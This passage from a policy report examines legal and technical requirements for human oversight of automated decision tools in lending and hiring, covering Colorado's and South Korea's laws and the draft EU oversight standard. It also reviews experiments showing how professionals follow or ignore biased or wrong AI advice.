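Before using the tool, the bank must tell the nurse that it will, and a prominent notice beside the application form is enough. If the bank refuses her, it must explain in plain language within 30 days what it decided and what part the tool played. It must also tell her how she can find out the tool's name, version and developer, and what kinds of data about her the tool used.

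American lenders already send refusal notices under federal credit law, and the bank can rely on that notice if it also contains what Colorado requires. The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would not allow a bank to cite only its internal standards. Naming the nurse's credit score and length of employment would be specific enough. That answer would still not tell her that the tool had counted a debt she no longer owed, so she would have to ask for her data and find the mistake herself.

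Once she finds the incorrect debt, she can have it corrected, but she cannot demand a correction of the score because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores. If the tool had every fact right but underrated people who have borrowed little before, the right to correct data would not help her.

She can also ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and know the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output". This wording is stricter than the EU's, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A breach is hard to prove from one case, since a reviewer who agrees with the tool may have reached the same answer after careful thought. A bank that upheld all of 2,000 refusals would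 find it harder to defend its reviews. *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that participants at the October public hearing on the rules asked whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the result.

The bank may refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* lists the factors in the adopted rules, including potential harm to the consumer, cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A bank that refuses must support its decision with specific evidence, which would probably be easier for a $300 overdraft than for the nurse's car loan.

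### Supervision during use and review on appeal

South Korea requires human supervision while an AI system is operating, whether or not anyone complains. Colorado requires human review only after a refusal, and only if the applicant asks for it, so the two requirements catch different mistakes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank refuses 3,000 loan applicants a year, 300 of them wrongly. If a loan officer spends ten minutes checking each refusal before it goes out, the checks take 500 hours. A hurried officer who notices only a third of the mistakes would still get loans for 100 people. If the bank instead reviews refusals only when applicants ask, and 150 ask, 30 of whom were wrongly refused, reviews of 40 minutes each take 100 hours. Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, they help only those 30 people, and the other 270 stay refused.

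Review on appeal takes less time per corrected mistake in this example, a little over three hours compared with five. But it helps fewer than a third as many people, because most of those with a good case never appeal. Some will not understand the notice, and others will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. An appeal can also come too late for an applicant who wanted a particular car.

The strongest argument for appeals is that the applicant knows things the bank doesn't. The nurse has a letter showing that she paid the debt. A loan officer supervising the tool would see the same wrong record the tool used and would probably accept its decision. But nobody appeals against being granted a loan, so a bank learns almost nothing from appeals about people it should have turned down, including those who will struggle to repay.

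A sensible bank would have an officer check refusals before they go out and would also give decisions a second look afterward. Colorado's law doesn't require the officer's check, and South Korea's five duties don't include a review after the decision.

### Testing after release

Neither law clearly requires anyone to measure whether a scoring tool still works a year after a bank installs it. In South Korea, the risk management plan and the safety documents could include regular tests, but none of the five duties specifies them. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires the provider to collect performance data throughout the system's life.

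In Colorado, the developer must give the bank instructions for monitoring the tool, but the Act doesn't require the bank to follow them. The August draft suggested that the instructions include ways to collect and analyse aggregate data. Under the 2024 law, the yearly impact assessment would have had to describe how the bank measured the tool's performance and monitored it in use, but the replacement has no similar requirement.

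The duty to disclose also covers only "known" limitations, so a developer that tests less may have less to disclose. If a developer finds that its tool underrates people with short credit histories, it has to tell every bank that uses the tool, but it has no such limitation to disclose if it never tests for one. The law doesn't make developers report accuracy figures either, so a bank may not notice that the test was never run. To get the test results, the bank has to ask for them and make them a condition of the contract.

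Banks could use appeals to learn how their AI tools are performing. If reviewers overturned 5% of the refusals they looked at in spring and 20% in autumn, the tool might have become worse, or different people might have started asking for reviews. To distinguish between these explanations, the bank would also need to review a random sample of refusals. The law doesn't require this, but the bank will already have trained reviewers who could do it.

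### Who checks

South Korea's science ministry enforces the Basic Act, but it promised not to investigate or penalise companies during a grace period of at least a year. The earliest possible date for a fine is therefore late January 2027. Even then, the ministry will first order a company to correct the problem and fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. For a large bank, the order and the publicity would surely matter more than the fine.

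In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The nurse cannot sue the bank for failing to send her a notice, but she can still sue under discrimination law if she has grounds. Each violation can cost up to $20,000, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), so a bank that sent no notices to 500 applicants could face a very large penalty. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can still be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

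The bill also sets aside $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that the department needs another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but 0.4 of an employee still cannot examine many scoring tools. Enforcement will depend mainly on complaints from people who received a notice and understood it, since people who should have received one and didn't are the least likely to complain.

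The court case could delay enforcement. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The duties still begin on 1 January, so companies may for a time have obligations that nobody can enforce.

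### The arguments over cost and scope

In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the sponsors of Colorado's law argue that people who lose a job, a home or insurance because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria used and to be able to correct mistakes. They also say the law is manageable for business. Republicans had attacked the 2024 version as unmanageable for business. Lisa Frizell, the Senate minority leader, argued in CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* that the 2024 version discouraged technology companies from coming to the state and had driven some away.

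Business groups still object to the rules under the new law. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that parts of the October draft went beyond the Act and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a statement is not binding. The request for more time has some force, since companies have six weeks between the adoption of the rules and the start date. It is weaker for the basic notices and records, which have been in the Act since May. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two consumer groups in asking instead for stronger rules.

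When South Korea's government published the draft enforcement decree for its AI law in November 2025, Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that civil society groups considered the regulation virtually non-existent, while industry feared for its competitiveness. ITIF, an American think tank, had criticised the Act's broad definitions and blunt triggers in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025). Lim Jung-wook, the head of a startup association, asked why Korean companies had to go first, as quoted in The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*.

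If no service in the country counts as high-impact, civil society has the stronger argument about lending, at least for now. But companies face uncertainty too, because the Act names loan assessments and the exemption rests on the ministry's interpretation, which a later minister could change. A bank deciding whether to build supervision into its scoring tool cannot be sure that it will never need it. Parliament could remove the uncertainty by writing the requirement of full automation into the Act or by ruling it out. Any change would probably come through an amendment, since the national AI strategy committee decided in November to revise the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

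## The draft European standard for human oversight

The EU, South Korea and Colorado all require people to supervise or review certain AI systems, but their laws set no measure of how well those people must do it. The EU leaves much of this detail to technical standards, and the one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft.

### How a standard makes a duty checkable

The word "effectively" in Article 14 of the AI Act is too vague for an engineer to test a product against, so a standard splits the oversight duty into requirements narrow enough to check. For a stop button, a standard might specify the state in which the system must come to rest and the maximum time it may take to halt, which a tester could measure by pressing the button.

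The Commission first sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in 2021, where experts from industry, academia and civil society write the drafts. In the next stage, called the enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on each draft. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, its officials attend the committee's meetings but do not write the text. The Commission then compares the finished standard with the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

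That reference makes it a harmonised standard and gives it legal effect. A provider that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means its system is taken to meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless an authority proves otherwise. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. A provider can also comply in another way, but then it has to show for itself that its system meets the requirements.

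A lenient standard could do real damage because the burden of proof moves to the regulator. Suppose the provider of a CV-ranking tool addresses automation bias with an on-screen warning. Today a regulator could ask why the provider thinks a warning is enough. If a harmonised standard accepted warnings, the regulator would have to prove that this one did not satisfy the Act. A demanding standard would help the regulator by providing something concrete to compare the tool with.

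### Which standards are ready

The prefix "EN" marks a finished European standard, and "prEN" marks a draft. Most of the standards that matter for the three duties are still drafts.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published; in the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began on 28 May 2026 |
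| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | Under development in July 2026 |

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers the procedures a company uses to manage the quality of its AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* lists human oversight among the standard's subjects. But according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), following the standard creates a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, on quality management. A provider could follow it fully and still have to show separately that recruiters can oversee its tool.

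Accuracy and robustness are covered less. The draft prEN 18281 deals with software that interprets images, so it wouldn't help the maker of a tool that reads job applications. The Commission also asked for a standard on robustness, but none of the European drafts listed in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, has that word in its title, though another standard may cover the subject.

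Delays in one draft can hold up others. Some requirements in the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), depend on the unfinished risk management standard. Human oversight was originally part of the same draft as logging and transparency, and AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, still referred to that combined draft in its interim advice on oversight last December. The committee has since split the combined draft into three parts.

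CEN and CENELEC took unusual steps in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the response to an enquiry is positive, the organisations skip the usual formal vote and leave the comments to be addressed in the next version. A fault that a trade union found in the human oversight draft in September could therefore remain in the published standard.

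Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who handles complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission in November to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The case for hurrying is that providers need time to redesign their products. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to the Official Journal, which published its reference on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. At that pace, the human oversight standard would arrive in the summer or autumn of 2027. The duties for hiring tools start that December, so a provider that waited for the final text would have a few months at most to redesign its product.

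### What the draft covers

*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, gives the table of contents of prEN 18229-3. DIN sells the full text, about 30 pages, for at least €105.20. That is a small sum for a software company, but a rejected applicant would also have to pay it to find out what a provider must do. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission has proposed free access to standards developed under EU law. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree.

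The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it applies to every sector. Its requirements begin with the provider identifying what could go wrong, and the next clause concerns the "reaction timeframe". In hiring, this could be the two days before the employer's system sends out rejections. With 820 unflagged applicants and 16 working hours, one recruiter would have about 70 seconds for each file. The recruiter could stop any rejection but would not have enough time to judge them all. The clause on "overload and conflict" seems the right place to deal with this.

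The draft also has a clause for cases in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible. For example, nobody could approve or stop each action of software that disconnects part of an electricity grid within milliseconds, but people can still set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards. The clause's heading uses the word "technical", so intervention that is merely expensive should not qualify. Otherwise, a provider could avoid real-time oversight by building a system that works too fast for its staff.

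The measures fall into three categories: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Alerts require the least attention, but none appears when the system doesn't detect its own mistake, for example when the CV ranker garbles a two-column CV. A recruiter who watches continuously might notice, although Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. A later review could show that two-column CVs scored unusually low, but too late to help those applicants. A hiring tool probably needs alerts for files it can't read and regular reviews for everything else.

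Article 14 lets a provider leave some measures to the deployer, and the draft has clauses on when this is acceptable and on "limitations on residual risk". These clauses may be among its most useful, because without a limit a provider could sell a tool that makes many mistakes and tell the deployer to check the results carefully.

The draft covers automation bias in two clauses, one on awareness and one on testing, which together take up less than a page, compared with about two pages for remote biometric identification. The testing clause goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness, but its value will depend on what counts as a test. A provider might test recruiters by asking them to define automation bias, or by giving them wrong rankings and counting how many they follow.

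Four further clauses cover what an overseer can do about an output. In hiring, a recruiter can disregard an AI system's ranking of applicants by reading the applications without it, or override the ranking by moving an applicant up the list. Reversing an output means undoing something that has already taken effect, such as a rejection. This is the hardest of the four to provide, because a rejected applicant may have taken another job. The fourth clause covers moving the system to a safe state. If the recruiter switches off the ranking, the system should go back to listing applicants in order of arrival, and should not stop halfway through sending a batch of rejection emails.

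The draft ends with requirements for documentation, including the instructions for use. The German technology association VDE, describing the earlier combined draft, says that this information will include the skills overseers need. That would help an employer decide which recruiter to appoint as an overseer.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes ways to check compliance, ranging from checklists to experiments.

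An auditor using a checklist confirms that the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This is quick, and a small company can afford it. But a recruiter can complete the training and still approve every ranking. The list could also grow without limit, since an auditor might ask about the overseer's skills, the length of a shift and much else. It is also unclear how often to repeat the check.

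In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers count how many wrong outputs they notice and correct. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by highlighting the passages that affected a score, but only for half of the recruiters. Experiments produce evidence about what people actually do, but they require expertise to run, and the results may not apply to another workplace. A provider might have to repeat the experiment after an update, and an employer might have to repeat it after a change of staff. Researchers could need many studies to reach a general conclusion about which explanations help overseers.

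Existing proposals tend to rely on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to two kinds of verification methods: controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of its seven methods for robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. These include confirming that an operator can take over at any time, but none measures whether the operator would know when to do so.

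Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a clear result can also be misleading. "Has the overseer had training?" has a yes-or-no answer, but a "yes" is little evidence that the training worked. It would be better to choose the method according to the claim. An auditor can inspect a stop button and try it out, but testing whether recruiters will notice bad rankings takes an experiment with recruiters.

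Some claims are hard to test by either method. People disagree about what makes a ranking fair, and several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so researchers may have no agreed answer for judging overseers' decisions. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best available.

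### Finding out why oversight fails

Gaube and colleagues offer a framework that falls between a checklist and an experiment. It grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and includes a template in which a company describes the AI system, the people who oversee it, the information they receive and the action they can take. The framework covers compliance officers as well as the people who check single outputs or study overall results.

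The framework breaks monitoring down into three conditions: the relevant information has to reach the overseer, who has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Suppose the CV ranker can detect two-column layouts. If the screen shows only a score, the recruiter never gets that information. If a warning appears in small grey type, the recruiter may not notice it. A recruiter who reads "layout problem" as a sign of a careless applicant will make the error worse. All three faults would reduce the number of errors recruiters catch, but they need different fixes.

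Intervention depends on the overseer's authority, skill and willingness to act, and on whether a suitable action is available at that moment. Productivity targets can weaken that willingness. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly may see a problem and not act on it.

The template has been tried on examples from hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring example, it showed a risk that two people officially responsible for oversight would each leave problems to the other. On an ordinary checklist, the second overseer might have counted as an extra safeguard. These trials were done on paper and did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards.

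### A test with planted errors

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out a wrong output (the signal) from a background that resembles it. This approach also provides a way to score overseers.

Suppose a provider gives recruiters 200 recommendations from its tool, each one to invite an applicant or not. The provider knows the right answers and has made sure that 40 of the recommendations are wrong. The recruiters don't know which. With invented figures, the results might be these:

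| | Rejected by recruiters | Accepted by recruiters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations | 16 | 144 | 160 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the recruiters rejected, 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations they rejected, 16 out of 160, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a recruiter could reach a hit rate of 100% by rejecting every recommendation.

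A measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard normal distribution (the bell curve) below which that proportion of the distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the average. Here z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ is about 1.96.

We can picture every recommendation as arousing some suspicion, with the recruiter rejecting those that arouse more than a certain amount. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, and d′ is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the recruiter can't tell the two apart.

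The measure separates the ability to spot errors from the willingness to reject recommendations. If the provider told the same recruiters to be more suspicious, they might catch 90% of the wrong recommendations and reject 25% of the correct ones. Their d′ would still be 1.96. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm, which d′ does not measure.

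With only 40 planted errors, the results are imprecise. The 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 60% to 86%, so the recruiters might miss anywhere from one error in seven to two in five. The interval for d′ is roughly 1.5 to 2.5, well above zero, so the test establishes that these recruiters could tell wrong recommendations from correct ones under these conditions. With 160 planted errors and the same hit rate, the interval for the hit rate would narrow to about 68% to 81%.

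Even these intervals assume that every judgement is independent, but if ten recruiters shared the work, three of them might have missed nearly all the errors that got through. The provider should report results for each recruiter as well as the total, because usually only one recruiter sees each applicant's file.

### From the test to the workplace

If rejecting a recommendation reverses it, the recruiters in the test correct 30 errors and introduce 16, which leaves 26 wrong decisions instead of the 40 the tool would have made alone. Oversight therefore reduces the error rate from 20% to 13%.

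In ordinary use, the tool might be wrong only 2% of the time, or in 20 of 1,000 recommendations. Recruiters with the same hit rate would correct 15 of those 20, but they would also reject 98 of the 980 correct recommendations. That would leave 103 wrong decisions, about five times as many as the tool would make alone. With these hit and false-alarm rates, oversight reduces errors only if the tool is wrong more than about 12% of the time.

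If a rejection leads to a careful second look, the only harm from the 98 false alarms might be lost time. A provider that reports a hit rate of 75% therefore also needs to report the false-alarm rate, how often the tool is wrong in practice and what happens after a rejection.

The hit rate may also be lower at work. Recruiters in a test expect to find errors, and in this test one in five recommendations is wrong. Someone who sees one error in fifty, late on a Friday with a target to meet, may stop looking. An employer can test recruiters under more normal conditions by mixing invented applications into their usual work, provided it removes them before they affect real applicants.

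The results depend on which errors are planted. Recruiters might catch every garbled CV but miss every case in which the tool undervalued a career break. Planted errors also cannot reveal a pattern across many decisions, such as slightly too few invitations to people over 50.

The test also doesn't show that automation bias caused the ten misses, since those applications might have been difficult. To find out, the provider could give the same applications to similar recruiters without the tool's recommendations. If that group judged 36 of the 40 correctly, compared with 30 in the group that saw wrong recommendations, the difference would suggest that the recommendations had caused some of the errors. A gap of six in a sample of this size could still be due to chance, so the provider would need a larger test to be confident.

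The basic test takes a manageable amount of recruiters' time. At five minutes each, 200 recommendations take about 17 hours, a third of the time needed for the quarterly phone calls in the earlier warehouse example. Preparing applications with reliable answers would take longer, but the provider could prepare them once and supply them to every customer. The employer could then test its own recruiters, whose performance matters more than that of volunteers in the provider's office.

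A single minimum hit rate for every high-risk system would be arbitrary, for the same reasons as a single minimum accuracy. But the standard could require providers to run such a test and publish the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the kinds of error they planted. An employer could then compare how well people oversee two tools, which a list of completed training courses doesn't allow.

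## An experiment on human oversight in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, has tested whether professionals stop a biased AI system from discriminating when they are free to ignore its advice. In the experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,411 people who work in human resources (HR) or banking in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to. They did not reliably stop the discrimination, though they didn't follow the advice very often either.

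### The applicants and the models

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. For the hiring part, each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, and the average was 61. For the lending part, each applicant said how much they would return from a loan of 100 points that grew to 300. They could choose any amount, and the average was 108, though some would have returned nothing.

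The team then trained models to predict whether an applicant would be in the top 30%. For each part, a "generic" model used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. This is a crude way to make a model fair, because income, for example, can partly stand in for gender. The team had first tried keeping both inputs and reweighting the training data to cancel their influence, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time.

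The generic models classified 91% of applicants correctly in hiring and 92% in lending, and the fair models classified about 84.5% correctly in both. For comparison, a model that rejected every applicant would have been correct 70% of the time.

### The choices

The professionals took part online in the summer of 2023. The researchers excluded about a third of those who started the survey because they failed questions about how the experiment worked. Of the 1,411 professionals in the final sample, 460 chose without advice, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 had advice from the generic one.

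Each professional first said which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and 10% called nationality irrelevant. The professionals then each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality, but not both.

Professionals who had a model saw an overall grade for each applicant and a separate grade for each characteristic, on a scale from two minuses to two pluses. The researchers produced these explanations with LIME, which estimates how much each characteristic raised or lowered a prediction. A professional using the generic model could therefore see that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman.

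The researchers also warned users of the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told users of the fair model that relying on it would prevent discrimination. Both groups knew they could ignore the grades.

Participants earned more when they chose well. An HR professional earned four points for each correct sum by one of the applicants they had chosen, minus a wage of 100 points, and a banker earned whatever the borrower repaid. At €4.30 per 100 points, average earnings were about €6 in HR and €4.40 in banking. Applicants received extra money only if somebody chose them, so those passed over because of discrimination lost a few euros.

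### What the professionals did with the advice

The advice had little influence. When one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher than the other's, the largest gap in the experiment, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic model as often as the fair one, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the fair one.

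They would have earned more by always following the models, as these averages show:

| | No advice | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sums by applicants HR professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums by applicants the model recommended | | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by borrowers bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by borrowers the model recommended | | 114.9 | 119.8 |

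Without advice, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and having a model didn't improve their choices.

When choosing alone, the professionals slightly favoured women. The researchers' regression implies that they would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. German professionals would choose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals had almost no preference.

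Italian applicants did worse with the generic model, which favoured Germans. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when choosing alone. The result for women is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter conference paper by the same team, concludes that the generic model turned a preference for women into discrimination against them. The detailed results in the 2025 report are weaker. The preference for women shrank overall and reversed among male professionals, and the model's grades for gender had only a marginal influence on choices.

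With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals remained biased against Italians. The model did not use nationality, but the professionals could still see it, so it still affected their decisions.

Each of these shifts was probably only a few percentage points, since even the strongest advice moved choices by about five points. But a shift of four points would change the result for 40 people in every 1,000 pairs, and a large employer might not notice the change without checking its overall figures.

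The researchers also tested an argument by the economist T. A. Khan that an unbiased model could help a biased manager discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager will hire a woman over a man only if she scores at least two points higher. The woman's true score is 7 and the man's is 6. Judging alone, the manager might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. With an accurate model, the manager would see that the gap is only one point and hire the man. In the experiment, though, the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with a model as without one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test was weak because the professionals made little use of the models.

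The professionals also rated the generic and fair models as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they had. Those who said they had relied on the advice were no more likely than the others to have followed it. Both results matter for audits that assess oversight by asking overseers about it.

### What the professionals asked for

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, seven of whom also joined group workshops. Most put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one German participant said. Some participants would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it suited the company's strategy.

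The overseers also thought they were better than the AI at judging soft qualities and at seeing how an applicant's details fit together. Gaudeul and colleagues admit that their explanations encouraged the second belief. LIME gives each detail a separate weight, which makes a model look as if it simply adds up the weights. The models in the experiment could combine details in more complicated ways, so the explanations misled overseers about how the models worked.

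The professionals wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. This was a reasonable request, because they were allowed to ignore the model but received no advice on when they should. For a hiring tool, useful guidance might tell recruiters to override a score when they have relevant information that the tool lacks, and to keep it when they have only a feeling about the applicant. The professionals also wanted to find out whether their decisions had turned out well.

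EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the unit that ran the study, repeats the call for guidelines and recommends showing people data on their own performance and possible biases. The full report adds that organisations should review overrides and test for bias in the final decisions as well as in the model. The recommendation to test final decisions follows most directly from the experiment, since a provider could have tested the fair model, found that it ignored nationality, and missed the bias of its German users. The experiment didn't test guidance or feedback, and the case for them rests mainly on what a few volunteers and experts said they wanted.

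### What follows for Article 14

The people using the generic model had much of what Article 14 of the AI Act requires. They knew what the model was for and how it was biased, they could see what each grade was based on, and they could disregard any recommendation. Some of the model's bias still affected the final decisions. A provider therefore can't show that people can oversee its system effectively just by supplying an explanation, a warning and a way to override it.

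The experiment does not show that human oversight doesn't work, because the professionals were never asked to prevent discrimination. The researchers paid them to find people who were good at sums or likely to repay, and the generic model's recommendations were the most profitable. Recruiters who are trained to look for bias and judged on it might behave differently. Every user of the generic model also received both the warning and the explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether either helped.

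The result also depends on what the professionals are compared with. Gaudeul and colleagues mainly compare professionals who had a model with professionals who didn't, which is the right comparison for an employer deciding whether to buy one. We would judge what oversight achieves by comparing the professionals with the generic model acting alone. That model gave gender high importance, so it would presumably have chosen men far more often than the professionals did. By this measure, the professionals removed much of the discrimination. But they did so by ignoring most of the model's advice, good and bad, so they also lost the benefit of its accuracy.

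The task was also very artificial. Recruiters normally read CVs and meet people, but here they had only six facts about each applicant and had to guess who was good at adding up numbers. Among professionals who received no advice, the applicants' characteristics and the professionals' own preferences together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, and much of the rest may have been guesswork. Oversight relies on people having their own idea of the right answer, and these people had very little information on which to base one.

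The models' accuracy figures are less reliable than they look. The team had too few applicants to set some aside for a separate test, so it used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The team acknowledges this may overstate how well the models would do with new people. The applicants in the 12 pairs also came from the 528 people whose results were used to train the models, which may help explain why the generic model's recommended applicants did well.

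The conference paper's main conclusion is that the professionals showed algorithm aversion (rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement) rather than automation bias. The professionals did ignore most of the advice, but whether this was a mistake depends on how good the advice was, and they had no track record to judge it by.

Even a better experiment could not show that a single choice of a man over a woman was due to automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been, and that people disagree about this when the issue is fairness. It suggests that expert testimony may be the only workable proof for now. The Joint Research Centre avoided part of the problem by looking for patterns across thousands of choices.

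### Experts who followed wrong advice

In medicine, experiments can compare decisions with a correct answer, and some have found the opposite problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises the best-known example, a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that predates today's AI systems. Twenty-seven radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

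Experience helped, but even the experts' accuracy fell by more than a third. The radiologists had reason to expect good advice from medical software, whereas the HR professionals and bankers had never seen their model succeed, and a third of them had just read that it discriminated. This difference in expectations could explain much of the gap between the two experiments, although the tasks also had little in common.

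A tool's average effect can hide harm to its most skilled users. Roy and colleagues also cite a study by Povyakalo and others on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the readers who were worst at telling cancers from harmless features, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best readers.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) found a smaller effect among 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a model's estimate. The model improved their results overall, but it also led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

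Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the model estimates 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the advice has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while family doctors in a study of cancer risk gave an AI system's advice about 0.54. In their own study, the researchers used a related statistical model and found that experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate, and more when they were short of time.

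A weight near 0.5 is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as the expert's own judgement, because the average of two such estimates is usually better than either. But when the advice is wrong, the same weight moves a correct estimate away from the truth. This weighting could therefore explain both the improvement and the 7%. To keep the improvement and avoid the 7%, experts would have to recognise bad advice, and telling them to trust the model less would not teach them to do that.

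Experts with more experience relied less on the model, as did those who were more confident working alone, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A supervisor should therefore be careful about treating an overseer's confidence as a sign of independent judgement.

### Cadets and members of the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report more encouraging results in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The researchers then usually showed them a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, and attributed it to either an AI system or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer.

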